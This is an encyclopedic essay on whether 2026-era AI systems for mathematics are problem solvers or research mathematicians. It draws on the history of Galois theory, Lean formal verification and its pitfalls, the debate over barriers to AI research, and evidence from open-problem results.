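# Are AI systems for mathematics problem solvers or research mathematicians?

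## What research mathematicians do and what the AI systems do

AI for mathematics (AI4Math) means building and using AI systems that prove theorems, compute, make conjectures or formalize mathematics. In 1976, long before language models, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem, which concerns the coloring of maps, by reducing it to a finite list of cases that a computer checked. From about 2016, researchers trained models to suggest steps in proofs and to search for examples. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), by Liu, a Stanford mathematician who also builds such systems, lists AI-assisted results that mathematicians and companies announced in 2026 on open problems, which are precisely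 stated questions that had no published answer. The list includes an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers.

Mathematicians disagree about whether AI systems for mathematics are problem solvers or research mathematicians. On one view they are problem solvers, because they prove or disprove statements that other people have chosen and made precise. A research mathematician does that too, but also chooses questions, forms concepts and theories, and makes results usable by others. Judging the dispute requires some understanding of what mathematical research involves and how the systems work.

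### The parts of research

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) divide mathematical research into choosing the questions, developing definitions and theories with which to approach them, and finding and proving the answers. Their project, *First Proof*, tests AI systems on unpublished questions from mathematicians' own work. It covers only the proving, which they chose because it is the easiest part to specify and measure, but they think most of the important work comes earlier, when people figure out what the question is. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about the three-dimensional sphere that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. Before he could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a kind of dynamics that describes how such objects change.

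Others divide the work differently. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, group new concepts and new conjectures under "discovery", and treat the construction of counterexamples, single objects that show a general statement to be false, as a separate category. Liu has six stages: discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. Most of these differences are only in how the work is grouped, but Liu's list also includes work that the threefold division leaves out. After a proof exists, people still have to work out why it holds, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere. Some mathematicians call this digestion, and part of the dispute is whether a system that leaves it to others is doing research.

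### From equations to groups

A piece of algebra from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries contains all three kinds of work, and one can follow it with school mathematics.

The equation x² − 6x + 8 = 0 is true for two values of x, 2 and 4, called its roots. A formula gives the roots of any such equation from its coefficients (here 1, −6 and 8) using arithmetic and a square root. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found similar but messier formulas for equations whose highest power is x³ or x⁴. Nobody could find one for the quintic, whose highest power is x⁵.

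In a work of 1770–71, Joseph-Louis Lagrange asked what the known formulas had in common instead of looking for a trick to solve the quintic, as Brunk recounts in *The development of Galois theory*. He found the pattern by looking at what happens when one swaps the roots. In the example above, the sum of the roots is 6 and their product is 8, and swapping the roots changes neither. The square of their difference also stays the same, which is why one can calculate it from the sum and the product alone: 6² − 4 × 8 = 4. So the difference is 2, and the roots must be 4 and 2. The quadratic formula follows the same steps and works for the same reason.

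The three roots of a cubic can be ordered in six ways. Lagrange studied an expression in the roots that takes only two values across all six orderings, which reduces the cubic to a quadratic. Four roots have 24 orderings, and a suitable expression takes three values, which reduces the equation to a cubic. Five roots have 120 orderings. Lagrange needed an expression that took at most four values and reduced the equation in the same way, but he couldn't find one.

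Paolo Ruffini argued from 1799 onwards that no general formula for the quintic exists, but his proofs had gaps and his contemporaries mostly did not accept them. Niels Henrik Abel settled the problem in 1824 with the first accepted proof, which was long and computational. However, according to *The development of group theory*, an article in MacTutor's online history of mathematics, Abel used existing ideas about rearranging roots and added little to them.

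It was still unclear why some quintics, such as x⁵ = 2, have solutions that one can write as a formula using roots and arithmetic, while others do not. In 1831 Évariste Galois explained the difference by attaching to each equation a collection of rearrangements of its solutions. In modern terms, these are the rearrangements that preserve every algebraic relation with rational coefficients among the solutions. Carrying out one and then another gives a rearrangement that is also in the collection. Galois called this collection a group, and such a formula exists exactly when the group has a certain structure. Brunk quotes him as urging, "Go to the roots of these calculations! Group the operations."

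Galois died in 1832 and his papers appeared only in 1846. Readers hoped for a practical recipe for solving equations, which he had never meant to supply. Joseph Liouville, who published the papers, missed the importance of the group concept. In 1854 Arthur Cayley defined a group abstractly, without reference to the roots of equations, as a collection of things of any kind with a rule for combining them. He also noted that matrices formed groups. MacTutor records that Cayley's papers on groups had little impact until he returned to the subject in 1878. By then Felix Klein had used groups to classify geometries, and it became clear that Euler and Gauss had been using groups in their arithmetic of remainders without having the concept, so one definition now covered facts about equations, geometry and arithmetic.

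Lagrange found a better question, Abel proved an answer, and Galois and Cayley developed the concept of a group. Abel settled the stated problem without that general concept, so a correct solution can come without a theory. The concept was useful beyond that problem, but able contemporaries took decades to see its value, and no check available in 1831 would have shown it to them.

### Problem solvers and theory builders

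Mathematicians were making this distinction among themselves long before AI. Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, distinguishes people whose central aim is to solve problems from people who care more about building and understanding theories. His test is which of two statements one agrees with more: that we solve problems to understand mathematics better, or that we try to understand mathematics to get better at solving problems. Michael Atiyah, a theory builder, told an interviewer in 1984 that he had never started with any particular goal except understanding. Paul Erdős posed an enormous number of problems and solved many others, but left much less theory. Gowers means these labels to describe priorities. He calls it ridiculous to suppose that anybody does only one kind of work, and he thinks mathematics obviously needs both.

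His essay is largely a defense of the problem solvers against colleagues who saw combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of finite arrangements) as a collection of unrelated puzzles. One of his examples is a short proof by Erdős. Suppose every pair of points in a set is joined by a red or blue line. If the set is large enough, every coloring contains k points whose connecting lines are all the same color. Erdős showed that 2^(k/2) points are not enough. His proof chooses the color of each line by a coin toss. For k = 10, that means 32 points, and the average number of single-colored sets of ten is about four millionths. Since the average is below one, some coloring must have none, though the proof doesn't show which.

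Gowers points out that the result is famous for teaching people to try a random arrangement when the best one looks as if it should be evenly spread, not for being difficult or having many applications. The argument introduced no new definition or theory, but it changed what other people could do.

Both of Gowers's types, theory builders and problem solvers, are researchers, and his problem solvers choose their own problems. In the AI debate, "problem solver" has a narrower meaning, because someone else supplies the problem. A system that could prove everything Erdős proved might still lack his talent for posing problems.

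### How a present-day system works

The core of these AI systems is a large language model, a program that writes whole arguments by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from the text so far. Software called a harness lets the model search the literature and run code, keeps its notes, and selects the text it receives at each step. Liu defines an agent as the model plus the harness. The harness can be minimal. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by sending it each question with a short instruction to work hard and come back only with a complete, rigorous proof.

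More elaborate systems propose and check proofs in a loop. Rethlas, which Liu helped to build, has one agent that drafts a proof as a chain of lemmas (intermediate results), ending with the theorem exactly as the user stated it. A second agent checks the draft and returns a list of errors and gaps, with hints for repair. The first agent then revises, and the loop continues until the second finds nothing wrong. The first agent keeps its memory between rounds, while the second starts afresh and sees only the draft and its references, not the reasoning behind them. The agents are separated this way because models, like human authors, tend to accept their own proofs too readily. The developers of *QED* (2026), an open-source prover, also separated the two roles, after finding that a shared context led to circular reasoning. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*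 (2026) describes the subtle gaps that agents overlook when they assess their own long arguments.

Danus, a successor to Rethlas, is organized like a research group. A main agent plans and assigns tasks but does no mathematics. Between three and nine workers each take a small piece of the problem, and a new referee checks each claim they submit. Accepted claims go into a shared graph, where any worker can use them without rereading the proofs. If a claim turns out to be false, the system deletes it and everything that depends on it. In one run, on a problem about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independence in linear algebra), seven workers accumulated 3,157 accepted claims in about five days, of which the final proof needed 499.

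Liu describes a test of language models as referees, using deliberately weak models and 200 solutions, 163 of them wrong. The referee was allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions. Within that limit, a single model caught about 54% of the wrong ones, and a vote over sixteen attempts caught 69%. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another decides whether each is real, caught 85%. Stronger models presumably do better, but a prose proof that passes such a review can still be wrong, which is the main reason for the interest in formal proof.

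### Formal proof, Lean and the kernel

A formal proof is one written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. The language most used in this work is Lean. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```lean
theorem one_and_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names and states the theorem. The second line is the proof, `rfl` (short for reflexivity), which has Lean check that both sides compute to the same thing. Changing the 2 to a 3 makes Lean reject the file.

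A small core program, the kernel, makes the final check. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. The result doesn't depend on who or what produced the object, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts, reading the error messages and trying again, without making the proof that finally passes any less reliable.

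Some AI systems divide a proof among agents that work in parallel. In *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent splits a goal into smaller claims, and the system accepts the split only once Lean has confirmed that the claims together imply the goal. Different agents then prove the claims at the same time. *Maestro* (2026) uses one coordinator to direct parallel workers in a shared Lean workspace. Such methods have become very strong at proving statements already written in Lean. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), an off-the-shelf model combined with recursive agents proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics contest.

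Lean's kernel certifies that a formal statement follows from particular axioms and definitions. Lean relies on three standard axioms, but an author can add others or write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference explains that Lean tracks both, and a one-line command lists which of these a theorem depends on. Lean's developers want more care for unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the same reference, groups with code that may be trying to trick the user. In their strictest procedure, a person writes the statement in a trusted file, and a separate tool builds the proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. This procedure would not catch a mistake in the trusted statement.

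Such mistakes are easy to make. Lean accepts this:

```lean
example : 2 - 3 = 0 := by
  rfl
```

Lean's kernel is working correctly when it accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. By default, Lean treats 2 and 3 as natural numbers, which have no negatives, and its subtraction on them stops at zero. Someone who meant the ordinary integers has proved a true statement, but not the one they intended. This kind of mistake can be much harder to spot in a research paper, with its own definitions and several layers of "for every" and "there exists".

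Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a language such as Lean, must therefore produce code that compiles and means what the source meant. Chen and colleagues tested both requirements on 143 problems from theoretical computer science. With GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, nearly all of their system's translations compiled, but only about 57–62% were faithful. Better models may narrow the gap, but Lean's kernel can't detect unfaithful translations, so a person or another system has to read the statement. In *AIProver* (2026), another system for translating research papers, Lean checks that the code is well formed and has no placeholders, and a separate judge assesses what Lean cannot.

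The kernel also can't show whether a theorem is new or important. It accepts a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 in the same way it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) treats novelty and significance as separate questions, using a search of earlier literature to assess novelty and expert judgment to assess significance.

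## The case that current systems solve problems but do not do research

Jiang and colleagues treat novelty and significance separately from correctness because they doubt that producing correct proofs makes a system a researcher. In the first version of their paper, released on 9 July 2026, they argue at length that AI systems now excel at proving well-defined statements but do not expand mathematical knowledge as research mathematicians do.

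Nine of the paper's authors are themselves developers or principal investigators of one of the four systems that *First Proof* tested in its second batch. Nearly all of the authors work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one of the senior authors is Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal. Much of the paper surveys how quickly such systems improved. On miniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style problems written in Lean, the best score rose from about 30% in 2021 to 99.6% (243 problems) in July 2025. The authors concluded from this that the field needed harder tests, and wrote that the gap to research-level mathematics "remains substantial".

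### The record on the Erdős problems

One source of evidence about research is the set of questions that Paul Erdős left in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023, and by August 2026 the list had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, they suit language models because most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models do better than elsewhere. They also vary widely in difficulty, so a system with uneven abilities can usually solve some of them.

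A public wiki on Tao's GitHub account records what AI contributed to each problem. In the first version of the paper, which used figures as of January 2026, the largest groups were formalizations of known proofs and searches that turned up older literature. New solutions that were mainly the work of AI, with no known earlier proof, formed a smaller group, though it was growing. A later version of the paper has counts up to 30 June 2026, with somewhat different categories:

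| What the AI did | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Worked with little human involvement; nobody found comparable earlier work | 57 |
| Worked with little human involvement; comparable earlier work turned up afterwards | 24 |
| Worked with little human involvement, building on earlier work known at the start | 37 |
| Worked with people whose involvement was significant | 116 |
| Searched the literature for earlier or related work | 77 |
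| Formalized a listed proof or result | 184 |

The table shows what kind of work the systems were doing. Formalization is by far the largest row, followed by collaboration with people. Even among the 124 entries where people did little, only about half (61) have no comparable earlier work. The counts are not success rates, because the wiki mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, one problem can appear in several rows, and nobody recorded how many problems people tried and gave up on.

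Earlier work matters because "open" on Bloom's site can mean only that he didn't know of a solution. On Christmas 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He believed this was the first time a language model had resolved, on its own, an Erdős problem that no human had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Price did better in early January with Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

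The same thing happened on a larger scale when a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. According to Jiang and colleagues, the team classified 13 as addressed, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Quanta Magazine gives four and nine, possibly because one solution was reclassified after someone found it in an older paper.

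### Problem 124

The claim about Problem 124 went wrong in another way. The problem is, roughly, whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of certain fixed numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, produced a proof that Lean accepted, and the first announcements presented it as a solution to a long-standing open problem.

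Jiang and colleagues explain that the formal statement left out key constraints of the original conjecture, so Aristotle's proof was valid but established only a weaker, related statement. The easier version counts 1 as a power (3⁰ = 1), which makes it much simpler to fill the gaps between sums. The harder version excludes 1, and the conjecture was still open.

For a contest problem, one can compare a new formal statement with a reference version written by experts. An open problem often has no reference version, so the accuracy of the formal statement depends on the person who writes it. On this view, a machine-checked proof of the wrong statement may be worse than no check at all, because it gives people false confidence. An expert on the original conjecture should therefore confirm the statement before anyone announces a solution.

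Still, this tells us more about a weak point in the process than about how well Aristotle reasons. Aristotle proved the statement it was given, as a person would have, though a person who knew the problem might have wondered why it was so easy.

### The five barriers

The paper names five barriers between solving and research. Later versions keep them, with more cautious wording.

The most technical problem is the shortage of formal data and good tests. Models learn from examples, and few formal ones exist. The first version compared a collection of about 5,600 formal problems with an ordinary-language collection of about 450,000 worked ones. Developers fill the gap by having models write formal statements and proofs, as with the 8 million theorem-proof pairs generated for DeepSeek-Prover. But translation into formal language is easy to get wrong. For example, a formal version of the theorem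 that every continuous function on a closed interval attains its maximum has to add that the interval's left endpoint is no greater than its right endpoint. Without that condition the interval may be empty, and then the theorem is false because there is no point where the function could attain a maximum. The paper's appendix mistakenly describes this case as "vacuously true", which shows how easily experts make such errors.

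The second barrier concerns relations between results. A mathematician who meets a new problem remembers similar ones, the lemmas that worked on them and the ideas behind those lemmas. Most benchmarks give a system one isolated statement at a time. The paper calls for a way to link informal concepts, formal definitions and proof fragments, so that a system can use what it found on one problem when it works on another.

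The third argument concerns exploration and the invention of concepts. One prover, STP, already alternates between making up theorems and trying to prove them, which gives it an endless supply of training material, but a made-up theorem can be valid and interest nobody. Evaluator-guided search programs such as AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modify candidate solutions, need a person to write the program that scores them, and nobody knows how to write one that scores definitions. In a later version, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a good new definition or lemma should simplify several separate tasks that played no part in producing it. Galois's groups would have passed this test only after Klein and others had found other tasks that groups simplified.

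The fourth barrier is that mathematical software is fragmented. Besides proof assistants, mathematicians use computer algebra, numerical packages and solvers that decide whether a set of constraints has a solution. These tools have different conventions, and some make assumptions without stating them. When a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by substitution. When it reports that no solution exists, a proof assistant can check the result only with a log of the solver's reasoning that it can reconstruct. Calling the tools is easy, but the paper argues that every step between them should also leave something that others can check.

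The last barrier is that these systems collaborate poorly with people. A mathematician may want to redirect a system, inspect a half-finished argument or find out which approaches failed, but a company that publishes only the finished proof offers none of this. Jiang and colleagues also point out that existing projects use many different interfaces, which nobody has compared under controlled conditions. A proper comparison would measure whether the proof succeeded, how much of the expert's time it took, how many errors people caught and how readable the result was.

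### Others who made the same case

This view was common in 2026, including among people who build the systems. In *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) say that programs like AlphaEvolve succeed at finding particular objects, such as good arrangements of points or spheres, but do not work with the general principles that connect one area of mathematics to another. They quote a late-2025 paper by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, who thought that models were often "doing impressions of thinking" even as they found constructions that human intuition had missed.

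Chen and Jiang name three abilities that they think current AI cannot match. The first is abstraction, as when Euler ignored the actual bridges of Königsberg and kept only how they were connected. The second is analogy, as when Riemann carried ideas from Gauss's theory of surfaces into the study of complex functions. The third and highest is building a whole theory, as when Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry. They offer historical examples rather than tests, and their claim about analogy is in some tension with an earlier part of their book. A few pages before, they credit language models with noticing connections between distant fields that a person might need decades of reading to see.

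On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of its Astra model, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, commented afterwards that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", as quoted by Alberto in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. His remark is perhaps more telling because his employer had reasons to claim more. Brown added that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success "(yet)".

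### What failed in the following months

In the first version of the position paper, Jiang and colleagues also predicted that the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and P versus NP were probably beyond current AI. Two months later, on 8 September, OpenAI released a 166-page solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with a Lean proof. It shows that a fluid starting from rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, and the Lean community certified the proof. P versus NP is still open.

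Limiting the prediction to "current" models doesn't help the argument much, even though the labs had newer and unreleased models by then. The paper presented its barriers as what kept solvers from doing research, but if the next model in the same line overcomes a barrier, getting past it mostly required waiting for that model.

Other judgments about the models' ability to prove theorems became outdated just as quickly. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that they could solve problems at about contest level, and Alberto thinks this was obsolete by May. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. After the August announcement, Alberto imagined a successor to Astra solving the Riemann hypothesis "next year".

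Whether the rest of the argument survives depends on which barriers were claims about proving power. Three of them were, at least in part.

OpenAI's agents finished the Lean work on Navier–Stokes in 17 hours, after 88 hours on the mathematics, despite the shortage of formal data that was expected to hold back formal provers. The complaint about evaluation has stronger support. An audit of five Lean benchmarks, which Jiang and colleagues cite in a later version of their paper, mechanically confirmed 398 defects, including false statements and theorems whose conditions nothing can satisfy.

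By July there was already evidence against the claim that missing links between results keep a system from carrying ideas across fields. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to it. A weaker version of the claim remains plausible, since in this case people, rather than the model, extended the idea to the next problem. According to Quanta Magazine, four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of real numbers.

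Fragmented tools were a similar kind of barrier. They make work slower and less trustworthy, but they plainly didn't prevent the big proofs.

The barriers of exploration and collaboration are separate from the ability to prove theorems. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had published exact versions of the Navier–Stokes question, two of which OpenAI's manuscript addresses. A system that settles both problems has still answered questions that other people posed. The word "yet" in Brown's remark was justified within weeks, but the famous proofs do not change his point about new branches and new conjectures.

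The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed an experiment that would test more directly whether AI systems can develop theory. A prover would be asked to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a statement about the size of certain whole numbers, from its elementary form alone, with no access to outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne's proof in the 1970s relied heavily on geometry developed by Grothendieck's school. To succeed, a system would have to find a replacement for that geometry or an elementary proof that everyone had missed. Sarnak's article reports no attempt to run the test.

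### The November version

Jiang and colleagues released a fourth version on 5 November 2026, covering work up to 20 October. They now write that the main bottleneck is "no longer proof generation alone" but turning a solver's successes into durable mathematical knowledge. They are also somewhat less confident about data than before, warning that simply comparing the sizes of formal and ordinary-language collections can mislead.

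Even this version was soon out of date. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function have real part 1/2. OpenAI's October collection of results included a proof that functions of this type have no zeros with real part above 7/8, apart from stated exceptions. The paper uses it as an example of a narrower result that people should not confuse with the full hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis came about two weeks later.

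Most of the new material is about how to judge claims. The authors object to labels such as "solved", "verified" and "autonomous" because each one hides several separate facts. They ask for evidence on six dimensions:

- Fidelity asks whether the formal or operational task matches the intended problem. This is where Problem 124 failed.
- Verification scope covers exactly what someone checked and under which assumptions. For OpenAI's results on Mahler's conjecture, about the volumes of convex shapes, the Lean proofs cover selected geometric bounds but not the related inequalities for functions.
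- Workflow and resources include the models, tools, stopping rules and cost. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes, which nobody should compare with a single chat session as if only the model's name had changed.
- Reproducibility depends on what others can rebuild or rerun. Anyone can inspect the Navier–Stokes manuscript and its Lean files, but the model that found the argument is internal to OpenAI.
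- Human contribution means a record of who chose the problem, supplied references, picked between approaches, corrected mistakes and wrote the explanation.
- Originality, significance and external review are the questions that Lean's kernel leaves open.

Strength on one dimension does not make up for the lack of another. The Riemann proof can be correct beyond doubt while people still argue about how much Alpöge steered it.

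OpenAI's October collection illustrates the worry about durable knowledge. The company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 719 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a construction they all used. Anyone building on the collection has to know which papers depend on which, and which ones Lean has checked. The counts are also weak evidence of how often the system succeeds, since OpenAI selected what to publish.

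The third batch of *First Proof*, released on 14 October, gave five systems 24 hours to answer ten research questions whose solutions their contributors had not published. Thirty experts scored the anonymous answers separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. A wrong answer could lose points, while a blank one scored zero. The best system, ProofCouncil, met the correctness threshold on nine problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, with one call per problem, met it on seven for $36. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four problems, and in one case its self-revision loop replaced an argument with a worse one.

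This supports the new version of the thesis better than anything in the July paper, since it measures the gap between a correct answer and one that other mathematicians can readily use. But a result of nine out of ten is hard to reconcile with the old version's claim of a substantial gap to research-level mathematics, at least for questions that are already precise and have fairly short proofs (the contributors' own solutions were at most twelve pages long).

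The six dimensions are good at stopping people from claiming too much for a particular result, but they apply only to results that already exist, and the July paper's criticism was largely about the work that comes before there is anything to check. A system could document its proofs perfectly on all six and never pose a question of its own. If developers can train for clear exposition, as they did for correctness, the bottleneck described in November may become outdated, as July's prediction did, but the barrier of exploration and concepts would remain.

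## The case that solving open problems is already research

People who think that AI systems already do research object that nobody requires human mathematicians to pass the barrier of exploration. If a young mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, colleagues would call the proof research even if its author had not founded a new branch of mathematics. People who hold this view add that the systems now answer open questions in many fields and have quickly passed each limit people set for them, so the systems will probably come to do the remaining parts of research too.

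### What earns credit in mathematics

In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked at OpenAI, says mathematicians prize open problems because solving one is the easiest way to show that you have done something both new and interesting. The answer is new if other people tried the problem and failed, and the fact that they wrote the problem down and passed it on shows that somebody cares. With luck, the solution also contains a technique that works elsewhere. For the same reason, Barak calls solving open problems with AI "a straightforward way to dispel the skepticism" of people who think it can't do research-level mathematics.

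Universities use a similar test when they award doctorates, since a thesis is supposed to show that its author can do original research. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, Lemire (2026) gives his impression, which he has not measured, that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks. If he is right, either the AI is doing research or a good thesis was never strong evidence that its author could do research.

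In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says that the real innovation in his most original preprint was the language behind its main theorem, especially two definitions, rather than the theorem itself. He never published that preprint and put his effort into a more tedious one, in which one of the definitions was the "magic ingredient". The language still spread and ended up in a 700-page book on the subject. His example supports the claim that mathematicians reward theorems, but in this case the theorem was not the most valuable part of the work.

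Barak doesn't think that solving open problems is the most important contribution to mathematics, and he points out that the emphasis on proving theorems is fairly recent. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous more for organizing known results than for discovering new ones. The Italians who found the formulas for cubic equations won jobs in equation-solving duels, and kept their formulas secret to go on winning. The argument from rewards therefore shows that AI systems do what mathematicians currently prize, though what mathematicians prize has changed over time.

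### The October release

Most of the evidence that the systems work across many fields comes from the collection of results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release within days and collected its statistics:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of those tried |
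| Full solutions | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solutions of special cases only | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the 372 |

Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems tried. Besides the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, Leech and colleagues count 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 estimated in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) that about six in ten of the results came with some Lean code. The 42% figure is probably lower because some of the Lean files cover only part of a result.

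The results fall into 17 fields. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) listed the ones he expected to follow most closely as a theoretical computer scientist. One is a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is intractable (NP-hard) to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked toward a proof for as long as he has known her. Another result shows that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory. A third settles a question Aaronson posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007. It shows that a quantum computer with access to a suitable classical lookup table can efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits, the opposite of what most experts expected.

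Specialists in other fields had similar reactions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short responses from mathematicians in the days after the release. Xiaolei Wu opened the section on group theory and found "almost all the major open problems in my field". Wu had expected this to happen about a year later. Tim Santens had considered the theorem on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, with its bound of 7/8, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick of his in the solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as they could be, and called the solutions "deeply creative".

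These results were cheap. Most came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI did not use the standard procedure for the 7/8 theorem and presumably spent far more on it.

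Strong critics of the AI companies' conduct no longer dispute that the models can solve open problems. In September, almost four weeks before the October release, 25 Fields medalists signed a declaration that Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that language models can now solve "major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", and that the companies' use of such problems as a benchmark harms the science.

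### The hundred most-discussed problems

Because OpenAI chose which problems to try and which results to publish, its totals don't measure how much of mathematics has changed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) uses a better measure, based on a list of problems that OpenAI did not choose. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 were resolved in each year since 1992, by mathematicians or AI systems.

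In the six months before the analysis appeared on 2 December 2026, 32 open problems were solved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The previous record for a single year was four, so the annual rate was about sixteen times higher than that record. djbinder describes the recent solutions as the work of AIs or of people with heavy AI assistance, so not all of the credit belongs to AI systems working alone.

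The same analysis gives evidence against a popular explanation for the wave, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A computer can easily search through many candidates for a counterexample, while a proof has to cover every case. If the systems were mostly searching, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of their results. Among the top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the October release, although the two figures are not independent because they share some results.

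In early August the evidence for an acceleration was much weaker. Mathematicians keep several lists of important problems, including those of David Hilbert, Stephen Smale, Ben Green and the Clay Mathematics Institute, and one for computational geometry called the Open Problems Project. By then AI had contributed to three solutions from these lists in 2026. Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Liam Price, who had helped to solve Erdős Problem 728, had resolved one of Green's problems with GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's Astra had settled half of another by constructing a "non-sofic" group, one that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate. Mathematicians had solved just under two of Green's problems a year from 2019 to 2025, so this was only a hint of faster progress, and there was no sign of it for the Open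 Problems Project.

Other signs from that period were ambiguous too. The number of combinatorics preprints posted each month roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of open problems can also shrink faster because more people look at them. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems on Bloom's Erdős site went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, mostly before AI had contributed much. For some, somebody had only rediscovered or checked a solution that was years old.

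The exponent of matrix multiplication was one of the clearest cases of a problem on which progress was not speeding up. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations, and mathematicians have looked for methods with a smaller exponent for decades. The record fell from 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.3713 in 2024, and humans proved every step. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better. The October improvement was almost thirty times as large as all the progress from 1990 to 2024. The famous lists of open problems changed as well, since the Navier–Stokes problem is on both Smale's list and the Clay institute's, and the Riemann hypothesis is on those two and Hilbert's.

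### The argument from trend

The speed of this change is the main reason to expect the systems to take over the rest of research. In August, Zvi Mowshowitz recalled in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that mathematics "used to be strangely hard" for language models and people used to gloat about it. A few years ago the models could not reliably multiply numbers. The Olympiad gold medals came in July 2025, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later.

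The best-known mathematician to argue from this trend is Jacob Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 and announced there that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that several mathematicians at the congress thought AI would not be good at building theories. Tsimerman was skeptical, noting that people had said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that a machine that could solve contest problems would never do research. He expects AI to become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do" very soon.

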